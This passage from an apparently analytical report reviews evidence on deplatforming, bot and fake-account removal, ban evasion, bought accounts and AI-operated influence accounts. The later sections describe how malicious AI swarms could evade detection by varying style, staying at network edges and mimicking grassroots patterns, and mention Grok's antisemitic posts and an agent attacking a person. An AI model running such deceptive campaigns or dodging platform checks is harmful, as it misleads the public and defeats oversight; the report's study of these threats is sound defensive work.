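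At first the publicity helped the forum. Searches for it rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision, and visits to its web addresses briefly doubled. When the forum was unreachable, members gathered in its Telegram channels, and on some days the forum and Telegram together had more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most of this migration ended when the forum came back online. Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival, saw no significant increase in activity.

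By the end of 2022, however, Kiwi Farms had only about half its former posts, active users and traffic. About 87% of its casual users had left, compared with half of its core members. Casual users come and go on any forum, so some would have left anyway. Vu and colleagues had no comparison group, and their data ends two months after the forum's second return, so the fall may not have lasted. They also couldn't see members who moved to sites other than Telegram or Lolcow Farm.

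The campaign failed to close the forum because each company could withdraw only its own service. Vu and colleagues call the effort concerted, and it was probably the largest of its kind, but the companies acted weeks apart. The administrator used the gaps to find new suppliers and eventually hosted the site through a company he had founded. Meanwhile, public pressure faded within weeks. The campaign's hashtag appeared in almost 900 tweets on 25 August but almost none by late September. The activist declared the forum dead and moved on. Vu and colleagues doubt that even a series of court orders against individual suppliers would work unless the authorities also stopped the people maintaining the site.

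### Browsing after Trump's ban

Wei and Yang used Twitter's ban on Donald Trump to test whether banning one very famous person sends ordinary users to fringe sites. They examined visits to 28 alternative sites, including social networks such as Gab and news sites such as Breitbart. Of the 12,400 Twitter users whose browsing they tracked, 4,387 provided data on these sites. Their page views there rose by about 6% immediately after the ban, then declined by about 0.15% a day. At that rate the increase would disappear in about 39 days, close to the end of the six weeks the study covers.

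People who started using alternative sites more did not generally use Twitter less. Wei and Yang conclude that leaving one platform and taking up another are separate decisions, which fits the evidence that many QAnon followers used both Reddit and Voat.

The response also depended on people's politics. Use of alternative social networks rose by 8.9% among people who had visited at least one right-leaning news page in early January, and by 12.3% among those who had visited ten or more. None of these networks was among the sites that gained the most users from left-leaning news readers.

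Right-leaning readers' visits to alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times also fell, by 5.2% overall and 12.3% among the heavier readers. Wei and Yang suggest that these sites had depended on Twitter users to share their links, many of whom Twitter had just banned. If so, a ban can send people to Gab and also reduce the readership of other fringe sites.

It is hard to attribute all this to Trump's ban. Wei and Yang left out the day of the riot and the day after, so their data before the ban covers only 1 to 5 January, which is very little for estimating a trend. A rise between 5 and 8 January could also be a reaction to the riot. To address this, Wei and Yang compared Twitter users with users of YouTube, which banned Trump several days later, and got similar results. But Parler closed three days after Twitter's ban, so some of the later growth on Gab and similar sites probably came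 from people who had lost Parler.

### Gab's gains and Parler's collapse

Buntain and colleagues tracked interest in four alternative platforms over a longer period. The table shows part of their data on American Google searches. Each platform's busiest month, such as November 2020 for MeWe, is set to 100. The last column shows each platform's score when compared directly with searches for Twitter.

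| Platform | October 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 | April 2021 | January score relative to Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | 2 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 47 |
| Gab | 2 | 100 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Telegram | 28 | 100 | 44 | 37 | 3 |
| MeWe | 3 | 72 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

By April, searches for Parler were below their October level, although the site had been back online since February. The closure therefore did lasting damage to Parler as a business, even though its users stayed active on similar sites. Searches for Gab in April were still three times their October level but had fallen 94% from their peak. Even at that peak, Gab attracted far less interest than Twitter.

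Hate speech rose well above its level in previous months on Gab but changed little on Reddit. Buntain and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused these patterns, since the riot changed American political discussion in many other ways. Their results fit the pattern on Voat and thedonald.win, where discussion became more toxic after people arrived from a larger site.

### Chance audiences and committed ones

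The 165 bans reduced attention by about half, but Parler's closure had no clear effect on total fringe use. The most likely explanation is that the two interventions affected different audiences. On a large platform, many people see an influencer's posts only because a friend shares them or the platform recommends them, and they won't search for that person on Gab after a ban. Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site and were willing to do so again when it closed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer this distinction between coincidental and deliberate attention as a conjecture.

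Suppose an influencer has 100,000 viewers on a large platform, of whom 90,000 come across his posts by chance and 10,000 are committed viewers who look for them. The platform bans him, and 8,000 of the committed viewers follow him to a fringe site, so his audience falls by 92%. When that site closes, 7,500 of them follow him to another. His audience falls by only 6% this time, because the viewers who found him by chance were already gone.

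Other results fit this explanation. Kiwi Farms lost most of its casual users but only half its core users, and the heaviest readers of right-leaning news were the most likely to take up alternative networks. The explanation would also account for why famous influencers lost a larger share of the attention they received, if more of their audience had found them by chance.

The studies also measured different things. If someone stops searching for Alex Jones because they now watch him on a fringe site, the change appears as lost attention in Google's data and as extra fringe use in a browsing panel. Both results could therefore be correct even if that person watches him as much as before.

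A direct test would use a browsing panel to record visits to a banned influencer's pages on every site, before and after the ban. It would also distinguish people who used to arrive through a feed from those who went straight to the page. Wei and Yang's data comes close, but it records only which sites people visited, so it can't show whether someone on BitChute was watching a banned influencer.

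## Removing bots and fake accounts

A ban affects a fake account differently from one like Alex Jones's. The operator has usually invested little in the account and can open another. Its followers, if it has any, don't know who runs it, so they have nobody to look for on Gab or in a search engine. Almost no reach should therefore migrate (M), and no supporters will create minion accounts as they did for David Icke. The ban's effect on reach depends mainly on replacement (P). The principals behind AI-operated accounts can also stay hidden and start again, so removals of bots and fake accounts are the closest measured precedent for removing AI-operated ones.

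Few researchers have studied the removal of bots and fake accounts, partly because most researchers discard bots before they begin. Cerulli and colleagues, for example, followed earlier work and excluded self-declared bots and any account that had posted two or more Reddit comments with identical timestamps. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people react to moderation, but they remove the accounts most relevant here.

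### Bots that promoted false cancer claims

The main exception is *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026), which measured bots and humans separately. The researchers took 81 claims about cancer that fact-checkers had rated false, such as the claim that marijuana cures it, and collected 268,280 possibly related tweets that American users posted between 2011 and 2021. A classifier trained on 2,000 hand-labelled tweets marked about 68% of the 268,280 as supporting a false claim. These came from 96,836 accounts.

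Karami and colleagues separated bots from humans with Botometer, a program that scores accounts from 1 (probably human) to 5 (probably a bot) based on features such as wording, followers and the timing of posts. Researchers disagree about the right cut-off, so the team averaged its results over cut-offs from 2.5 to 4. By this measure, 48.5% of the scored accounts counted as bots, and they produced 59.1% of the activity.

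The researchers then looked for lasting changes in the monthly figures after Twitter introduced three kinds of measure: removing accounts and posts, making them less visible, and adding labels or other information. Their model is an interrupted time series that also allows for seasonal patterns and for each month's resemblance to the months before it. Without those adjustments, it comes down to

log₁₀ Y = c + β₁R + β₂V + β₃L

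Here Y is an outcome such as the monthly number of bots, and R, V and L switch from 0 to 1 when removal, reduced visibility and labelling begin. The coefficients are interpreted as in Jhaver and colleagues' model, but with powers of 10 instead of e. With the number of bots as Y, the coefficient for removal, β₁, was −0.804. Since 10^−0.804 is about 0.16, this corresponds to an 84% fall in the number of bots.

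| Measure and starting date | Number of bots | Bot activity | Number of humans | Human activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, February 2017 | −84%* | −98%* | +71% | +77% |
| Reduced visibility, June 2018 | −87%* | −86%* | +10% | −1% |
| Labelling, September 2020 | −72%* | −33% | −48% | −50% |

Only the changes marked with an asterisk are statistically significant. Karami and colleagues conclude that the measures had a lasting deterrent effect on bots but perhaps not on humans. They suggest that people keep believing false claims after a correction, and that some who lose an account carry on elsewhere.

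### Reasons to doubt the size of the fall

Because the model uses logarithms, the three effects multiply, so all three measures together leave 0.16 × 0.13 × 0.28, or about 0.6%, of the bots. If 1,000 bots a month would otherwise have promoted false cancer claims, about 6 would have remained by late 2020. Removal and reduced visibility alone leave about 0.2% of bot activity.

Twitter can't have eliminated bots this thoroughly in general, since Karami and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that bots made up 45% of the accounts in another Twitter discussion. The operators of the cancer bots may have switched to a more profitable subject, in which case their bots would still be active but would no longer appear in a search for 81 cancer claims.

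The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Combined activity by bots and humans fell by an estimated 92% after removals began. If human activity had not fallen, humans could have produced at most 8% of the total beforehand, yet they produced 41% of it over the whole period. The figures would be more consistent if the true falls were smaller, which the margins of error allow. The 95% confidence interval for the 84% fall for bots runs from about 51% to 95%.

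A bigger problem is that Botometer could score only 66.9% of the accounts. Twitter had already suspended 14.2%, and most of the other unscored accounts had disappeared or become private. The analysis therefore includes only bots that Twitter had not removed by the time of scoring. A bot that promoted a false cure in 2019 and lost its account in 2020 is not counted as a bot in either year. The study would overstate the fall in bot activity if the suspended accounts were mostly active in later years, and understate it if they were mostly active earlier. Karami and colleagues could check this by plotting the suspended accounts' tweets by month.

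The researchers dated each measure from a Twitter announcement, although enforcement may have tightened gradually. The September 2020 announcement concerned "civic conversation", and it is unclear why such a policy would lead 72% of the remaining cancer bots to stop. The model's estimates may include changes that Twitter's measures didn't cause. Google searches for "cancer" stayed steady, which makes a general loss of interest in the disease unlikely. But the researchers had no comparison platform, so they can't rule out a change that affected bot operators everywhere.

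Bot scores also misclassify people, especially at low cut-offs. But random mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, so they don't easily explain why bots declined and humans didn't. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between the groups after removals began is nearly three times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance.

The estimated effect of removals on the number of humans was not significant, but it is very uncertain, with an interval from a fall of about half to an almost sixfold increase. After labelling began, human activity fell by an estimated 50%, more than the estimated fall in bot activity. The study is reasonable evidence that bots declined more than humans after Twitter began removing accounts, but it is not good evidence that removals leave human behaviour unchanged. McCabe and colleagues' much larger panel of real voters suggests that removals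 do change it.

Karami and colleagues describe the fall as deterrence, but the number of bots would also drop if Twitter deleted them faster than their operators replaced them. Operators do sometimes post less even when they keep their accounts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found that accounts with a false or outdated American location posted 13.1% less after X began showing where accounts were based. The cancer data can't distinguish deterrence from faster deletion, and they end in 2021, before language models could run accounts convincingly.

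### How long a replacement lasts

An operator who replaces every lost account can still lose most of their audience. Suppose an operator always keeps n accounts running, each gains g followers a day, and the platform removes each one after L days. If the accounts start on different dates, their average age at any time is L/2, so the operator has about

n × g × L/2

followers. With 100 accounts that each gain 10 followers a day, that is 30,000 followers if accounts last 60 days but only 3,000 if they last 6. The number of accounts never changes, yet faster removal has cut the audience by 90%.

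Counts of removed accounts are a poor measure of reach because they don't show how long the accounts lasted or whether anyone saw their posts. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). Its estimate of fake accounts' share of daily users still rose from 4% to 5% over that period, though the share might have been far higher without the removals.

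Wikipedia has better data on how long replacement accounts last. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* examines 8,551 cases in which someone opened a new account after a ban and the site later banned that one too. The new account typically appeared just under five days after the ban. The original account had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, while its replacement lasted three and a half days and made 6. If this pattern repeated after every ban, the person would be active about 42% of the time.

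In 31.8% of cases, though, the replacement lasted longer than the original. These replacements used fewer swear words than the original accounts, and their usernames were less similar to the originals. People who came back had also been more careful than other banned users before their bans. Their original accounts lasted 18 days, compared with four hours for those of banned users who did not return.

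The dataset leaves out anyone who returned without getting caught, so replacement accounts probably last longer on average than these figures suggest. The omission could be large, since Reddit moderators identify only about 10% of evaders, according to Reddit figures that the paper cites.

The researchers' software could compare a new account with a banned one after the new account's first three edits and estimate whether the same person ran both. Given a real match and an ordinary newcomer, it would rate the real match as more suspicious about 85% of the time. But the test data contained about 57 ordinary newcomers for every returning user, so a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of newcomers would flag nearly six innocent people for each evader in the data. The software did much better when moderators already knew that an account belonged to an evader and needed to find the matching banned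 account. Given about 50 recently banned accounts, it ranked the right one in its top five 99% of the time.

These are mostly individuals, who have to write every edit themselves. An organisation with paid staff can prepare replacements in advance.

### State-run networks that return

In June 2020 Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, searched for successors. They identified 13 live accounts that closely resembled the removed ones, then collected those accounts' contacts that had joined Twitter in 2020. This gave them 7,973 suspected members of the network, including 169 they consider direct replacements for removed accounts. By December 2021 Twitter had suspended about 31% of the 7,973.

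The operation seems to have begun the handover before Twitter's announcement. Almost all of the removed accounts that were active in 2020 stopped posting in January. That month they retweeted or mentioned the newer accounts 530 times, often urging their followers to follow the new accounts. A replacement promoted this way doesn't have to build an audience from nothing, so the operator loses less when the old account is removed.

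The figure of 7,973 is probably too high, because real AKP supporters would also follow such accounts. Merhi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell removed accounts from ordinary Turkish users, and it grouped most of the suspects with the removed accounts. Because the comparison was with ordinary users, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise support for the AKP. The 169 suggested replacements are better evidence of a return, though they amount to only about 2% of the accounts Twitter removed.

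Two larger networks have kept returning for years. One, Doppelganger, is a Russian operation that imitates news sites and spreads its material through fake accounts and advertisements. Michigan Public (2023) reported that by August 2023 Meta had removed thousands of Doppelganger's accounts and pages and blocked more than 2,000 of its web domains within a year. The operation kept trying, but according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, the company quickly blocked most of its attempts to obtain accounts or run advertisements.

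Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's services stopped in late January 2026, then resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary before its election. The organisations behind it also ran smaller campaigns under separate identities. Meta removed three of these, which had about 1,300, 9,000 and 20,000 followers, though the last figure counts people more than once if they followed several of the campaign's accounts. Meta concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." This is a case of replacement, because the same organisations ran the new campaigns.

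Meta says the original Doppelganger operation, by contrast, builds no audience on its services, and that its systems typically block the operation's advertisements before anyone sees them. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes instructions from the operation's managers to post 50,000 comments a month in Ukraine, with a goal of 10 million monthly engagements. The survey found no public measure of how many engagements the operation achieved, so outsiders can't check Meta's assessment.

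The second network, known as Spamouflage or DRAGONBRIDGE, promotes China and criticises the West. The table combines figures from Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* with its figures for 2023.

| Spamouflage on YouTube | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels disabled | 53,177 | Over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
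| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | Over 65% |

The network replaced tens of thousands of channels in a year, but most of the channels that Google disabled in 2023 had no subscribers. The proportion of its videos that reached 100 views rose from 17% to as much as 35%, though these may not have been real viewers. Google found that most of the little engagement the network received in 2022 came from its own accounts.

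It is unclear how much of this failure removals caused. Spamouflage operated on more than 50 platforms and forums, and Meta still called it unsuccessful, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Fights Sprawling Chinese ‘Spamouflage’ Operation*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that almost all the followers of Spamouflage's Facebook pages came from outside the countries it targeted, probably because its operators had used companies that sell fake engagement. The network may have performed badly on almost every platform because people did not want its content.

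Google and Meta report on their own enforcement, and only on the networks they caught. Some fake networks gain an audience before they are caught. Meta removed one in 2026 that was run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients. Its pages had about 184,200 followers.

Operators who already have accounts elsewhere don't need to migrate after a ban. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that in 2023 Meta named 90 X accounts linked to networks it was removing from its own services. Some of the networks' Facebook posts contained abbreviations used only on X, apparently because the operators had copied the posts from X unedited.

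### Buying an audience

Fast removal works mainly by keeping accounts from getting old, so an operator who can buy an older account avoids much of its effect. Meta's 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that the company believes someone was storing until they were old enough to be useful. Such accounts have few followers, but other older accounts come with an audience.

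*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) tracked 4,641 YouTube channels listed on a marketplace for social media accounts. A channel keeps the same identifier when its name changes, so the researchers could follow it after it went on sale. Over about five months, 1,024 of the channels, with more than 193 million subscribers in total, took on an entirely new identity. The average disclosed sale price, across accounts on several platforms, was $731, although the researchers suspect that larger sales happen in private.

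Most subscribers stayed after a channel was repurposed. Over the next 12 weeks, the repurposed channels gained subscribers on average, and faster than listed channels that had kept their identity. About 85% of all the listed channels still existed after 200 days, with no significant difference between the two groups. On Wikipedia, a typical replacement account lasted three and a half days.

The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the repurposed channels may have broken only the rule against selling accounts. Of all the repurposed channels, 53% switched to subjects that YouTube regulates closely, such as politics, health, gambling and cryptocurrency, but Cuevas and colleagues did not check whether the videos were false or harmful.

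Subscriber counts also exaggerate reach, since people who lose interest often don't unsubscribe. The repurposed channels had nearly twice as many subscribers on average as a random sample of other channels, but their videos averaged about 114,000 views, compared with 211,000 for the other channels' videos. Part of that gap may be because the other channels were older and their videos had been collecting views for longer.

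Channels outside the marketplace also change identity in this way. Cuevas and colleagues estimate that 0.25% of a random sample of about 1.4 million channels did so within three months. They don't know who the buyers were, so they can't tell how many had previously been banned.

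## What is known about accounts run by language models

Most research on removing bots covers the years before language models could hold a convincing conversation. In 2026 X, formerly Twitter, removed tens of thousands of accounts that it said chatbots were running. Researchers had already forecast a more capable group of AI agents that conducts a propaganda campaign almost by itself. The public evidence, including the removals, doesn't prove that this forecast has come true.

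### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) made the forecast in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a preprint whose final version appeared in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write and how they write it. By their definition, the agents also need very little human oversight, can work on several platforms at once, and adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies.

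Detection software looks for accounts that, like scripted bots, behave too similarly to be independent. A swarm run by language models could avoid this similarity by giving each account its own profile photo, slang and posting hours.

Suppose a swarm of 500 accounts promotes the claim that a vaccine causes infertility. Some accounts join groups for new parents, and others join groups for runners. Each one makes ordinary conversation for months before mentioning the vaccine, and keeps a record of who seemed sympathetic. When worried questions get more replies than flat assertions, all 500 accounts switch to asking questions.

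Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could work at the edges of a social network instead of becoming central accounts. A platform that looked for central accounts to ban might then find none. The agents could also like posts to make a view seem popular, and likes would then no longer show how many people approve of it.

According to the paper, these harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content. Its evidence concerns the separate parts of a swarm. For example, models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, and AI tools have let propagandists publish more without losing credibility. None of this evidence shows a whole swarm operating on a real platform.

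The paper's main historical example, a 2016 Twitter campaign run by human staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency, is also a reason for caution about reach. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. But Spamouflage produced videos in bulk, and most of them got fewer than 100 views.

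### A stricter definition and no confirmed case

Schroeder also led a second paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), on the risks in Africa. In it, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

They also define a swarm more strictly, as several agents with lasting roles or identities that coordinate, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. The definition excludes a swarm's potential capabilities and harms, so a network doesn't qualify just by being large or persuasive. The table applies their distinctions to an invented campaign with 100 accounts.

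| Type of campaign | How the 100 accounts work |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Staff ask a model for posts, then choose and publish them |
| Centrally managed personas | Models write as 100 invented people, following a plan that staff set |
| Adaptive swarm | Agents divide up the work and change tactics as people respond |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the aim of the campaign |

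The accounts in the first row are not AI-operated, because a person approves each post. Those in the second row are AI-operated if nobody checks the posts, but they still don't form a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues treat the last row as speculative.

Some researchers expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones. People supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while models supply volume, translation and variety. Experiments show that small models on ordinary computers can write short political posts in the voice of an invented person faster and more cheaply, but nobody has tested such models in a coordinated real-world campaign.

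A good swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against the forecast than it would be if the forecast were about clumsy bots. But the difficulty of detection doesn't support the forecast either, because it could be used to explain a lack of evidence indefinitely.

### What X removed in 2026

X's July removal comes closest to a removal of AI-operated accounts in the strict sense. According to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026), the company was trying to eliminate automated replies and fake engagement. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". His description nearly matches the definition of an AI-operated account. X counted the accounts itself, and Bier's quoted statement doesn't explain how the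 company identified them or how many people saw their posts.

Follower counts would not measure how many people saw these replies, because an account with no followers can still reply to a post that a million people see. An operator who replaces a banned reply account may therefore not have to build a new following. The replies' audience depends on where X placed them in each conversation, which outsiders don't know.

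Montti (2026) reports in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that X also posted live updates on its campaign for 24 hours, covering how the spam was changing and how X was responding. The updates suggest that operators adapted quickly, but they don't measure how much spam was left. One user told Bier it felt as if millions of these accounts remained. Another complained of automated replies from accounts that used automation only occasionally, which a count of chatbot accounts could easily miss.

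In August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, a much larger discovery but one with a weaker connection to AI. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy. They claimed, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and some posted cartoons of data centre operators getting rich.

TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the accounts' reach or what the other accounts were doing. X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its authenticity rules, so it may not have removed all 200,000.

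X also did not say that language models ran the farm, and the number of accounts is no evidence that they did. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, notes that Twitter found a network of the same size in 2019. It consisted of 936 accounts targeting the Hong Kong protests and about 200,000 more that mostly posted spam. Twitter said it was suspending the larger group before those accounts became substantially active.

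Zhang also quotes Bier's January 2026 statement that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest, using a pool of 5–10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. That pool could supply 25 to 50 networks as large as the one X found in August. Bier gave no method for his estimate, and X has not linked the August network to this pool. If he is right, the supply of old accounts may matter more for replacing banned networks than the cost of opening new accounts. An account's reach also doesn't measure the harm from flooding, which is meant to hide other people's posts.

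X made its third announcement on 14 October, before the American midterm elections. *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations, linked to Iran, Russia and China. X said the accounts had posted and amplified content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum". *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) notes that X gave no breakdown by country.

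The statement Sunil quotes also shows why it is hard to learn about AI from these announcements. X said it had acted under its Authenticity Policy, which it applies to both spam networks and influence operations. An account can break that policy whether a person, a script or a model writes its posts, so X does not need to find out which before suspending the account.

A week earlier, X had introduced a check that might eventually produce better counts. Suspect accounts must submit a selfie video or use their device's face or fingerprint recognition (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Passing the check shows that a person was available at the time, but that person could still let a model continue writing the posts.

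### The 968 accounts of 2024

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, which it described as AI-enhanced. X suspended the accounts. The department said the operators had used AI to create fictitious profiles, many posing as Americans, and then used those profiles to promote Russian government messages. As the department described it, AI helped create the accounts, but people ran the campaign.

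The department also seized two domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for registering accounts. Unlike a suspension, the seizure made it harder to register replacement accounts, at least until the operators bought new domains. Nobody seems to have measured how long that took.

| Accounts | Who counted them | Did a model run them? | Audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
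| 968, July 2024 | US Justice Department | AI created profiles, people used them | No figure announced | No measurement announced |
| 42,000, July 2026 | X | Yes, according to X | No figure announced | 24 hours of updates from X |
| About 200,000, August 2026 | X | X did not say | No figure announced | No measurement announced |
| Over 13,000, October 2026 | X | X did not say | No figure announced | No measurement announced |

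### Campaigns that people ran with AI's help

OpenAI has different evidence about influence campaigns, because it can see what their staff ask ChatGPT to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one, both run by people, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also controlled a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know that Russians were behind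 it.

The campaign's greatest success relied on a conventional hoax. The staff said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one of these events took place, and a Polish outlet repeated the report. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

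The Iranian campaign relied more on AI for its writing. Its staff invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve the articles written in their names and to pitch those articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The staff also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

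OpenAI rated the campaigns' impact on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the Russian campaign a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The Iranian articles and comments make a useful comparison because the same people produced both with the same model. The articles gave them access to an outlet's existing readers, while the comments had to attract attention on social media. Across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

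If that pattern holds generally, removing fake accounts removes the part of a campaign with the least reach. But the ratings are one company's judgement, and the Russian staff sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. An outlet's follower count also doesn't show how many people read a particular article.

Other operations were more automated. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people asking ChatGPT for code to log in to fake accounts automatically and manage their interactions on several platforms. An account run this way is closer to being AI-operated, although a script that logs in and posts doesn't choose what to write. OpenAI also reported on a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres, similar to the one X found in August, though nobody has shown that the two involved the same accounts. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully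 beyond its own activity.

OpenAI may be least likely to see some of the most automated campaigns, because an operator who wants a model to run thousands of accounts unsupervised can host one on their own computers, where no AI company can read the prompts. CyberScoop describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run or developed Chinese models. OpenAI knew of only one ChatGPT account connected to the operation and learned about the rest of it from reports uploaded to that account. The operation also flooded platforms with false complaints to get dissidents' accounts banned.

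Only scattered information is available about what happened after OpenAI's bans. Banning a ChatGPT account doesn't remove what its user has already published. When NPR reported on the Iranian campaign, one invented author's posts were still on the American site Daily Kos, while another outlet had taken down its fake authors' pages. Some operators come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in 2024 and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

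### Grok on X

Harmful posts by a company's own chatbot have also led to restrictions. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on X from its own account. In May 2025 it started bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

In July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. The company apologised and said that a code update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts. It removed the code, and Grok resumed replying in text within days. X briefly suspended the account in August, which Musk called an error.

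Grok came back under the same name, so it had no following to rebuild and xAI had no reason to open a replacement account. xAI could also correct the cause directly, which no platform can do with Alex Jones. Both advantages depended on one company controlling the chatbot, its account and the platform, which is unusual. By contrast, the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was anonymous.

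A simple before-and-after comparison of Grok's reach cannot show the effect of the July restriction, because the restriction was too short and xAI changed too much at once.

### The missing measurement

None of the studies of deplatforming, including Jhaver and colleagues' work on Twitter and the research on Parler, measures a conspiracy community's reach after a platform removed AI-operated accounts. Karami and colleagues' study of cancer bots comes closest, but its data ends in 2021. None of X's 2026 announcements about removing accounts gives reach before and after the removals or identifies a conspiracy community that the accounts belonged to.

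The July removal could still support such a study if X gave researchers the names of the 42,000 accounts, the dates it removed them and the number of views their replies received. Researchers could then look for conspiracy communities where these accounts had been active and compare them with similar communities where they had not. They would have to count views of both the remaining members' posts and the chatbots' posts. They would also have to keep checking for new accounts that behaved like the old ones, because otherwise they would mistake successful replacements for growth in the community.

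## Whether the evidence carries over to AI-operated accounts

Until someone measures the effect of removing AI-operated accounts, anyone who wants to predict it has to reason from bans on people and scripted bots. That reasoning has four premises:

1. A few hubs hold most of a community's reach.
2. A ban destroys an audience that takes a long time to rebuild.
3. Migration recovers only part of the lost reach.
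4. The prospect of a ban deters rule-breaking.

If all four are true of AI-operated accounts, removing those accounts should lower a community's reach for a long time. The second matters most, because a principal who can replace an account for a few cents loses little except the account's audience.

### Hubs and shared traces

Twitter banned one in 400 users in the voter-matched panel, and those users had shared 24% of the misinformation links. An AI swarm without central accounts would have no such small group to ban. If 1,000 accounts have equal reach, banning ten of them removes only 1% of the total reach.

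The surviving accounts could also post more to make up for the loss. Karami and colleagues argue that bots can't do this on a large scale, because unusually high activity attracts enforcement. But if a platform bans 100 of 1,000 accounts, each survivor has to post only 11% more, which is too small an increase to look unusual.

Views are spread much less evenly than that across existing AI accounts. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 TikTok accounts that post AI-generated videos in bulk with little human involvement. Some may not be strictly AI-operated, since a person may still approve each video. In one month, the most viewed account got 98 million views, seven times as many as the tenth. Another account posted 167 videos that averaged 915 views.

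These hubs may not last, though. None of the ten accounts that posted the most was among the ten most viewed, and an account's success often came from a few viral videos. If luck plays a large part, banning the current leader may remove an account that was about to fade anyway, while the principal's other accounts still have the same chance of a viral video.

The first premise is therefore only partly true of AI-operated accounts. A platform may still be able to find many of them at once, because accounts with the same principal often share a phone number, a device or the software that registered them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and looked for patterns in how each seller had registered them. One seller's software, for example, completed the sign-up form within a second. Several million other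 accounts matched the patterns, and Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered.

A model can't hide traces such as a shared phone number by varying what it writes, although an AI agent could fill in a form at a human pace to look like a person. Schroeder and colleagues warn that attackers may train AI swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots campaigns. That would disguise how the accounts behave, but not a phone number they share.

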